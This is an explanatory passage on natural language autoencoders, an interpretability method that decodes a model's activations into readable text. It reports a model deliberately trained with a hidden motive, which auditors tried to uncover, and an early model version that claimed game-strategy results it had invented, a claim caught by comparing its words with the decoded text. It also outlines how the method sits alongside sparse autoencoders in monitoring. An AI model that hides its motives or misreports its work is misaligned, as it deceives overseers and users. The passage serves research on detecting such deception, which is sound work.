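Anthropic has also used a method without latents, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The text has the same role as the active latents in a sparse autoencoder, but a person can read it without looking up labels.

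Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated or human auditor had to work out the motive from the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors using the autoencoders succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those using other interpretability tools, though most attempts still failed.

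Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses this method in its section on the model's internals, as does the earlier card for Claude Opus 5. The Mythos section doesn't mention sparse features. An automated investigator read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged and compared the model's words with the decoded texts. In one case, an early version of the model wrote that a new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in its test runs, although the model had no way to run the game. The decoded text for those words described the results as invented. People reviewed the flagged behaviours, and the company found no sign of significant misalignment in them.

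As with latents, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the text the new method produces is correct. Anthropic found that the decoded texts sometimes mention details that are not in the conversation. A reader can catch these errors by checking the transcript, but errors about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. The company therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and tries to confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description may identify an activation without explaining the model's behaviour.

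Sparse features may also remain in use because they take less compute to extract. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A sparse autoencoder needs only a matrix multiplication and a selection step per activation, so researchers can use it to scan long transcripts for known latents and run the slower method only on the passages it flags.
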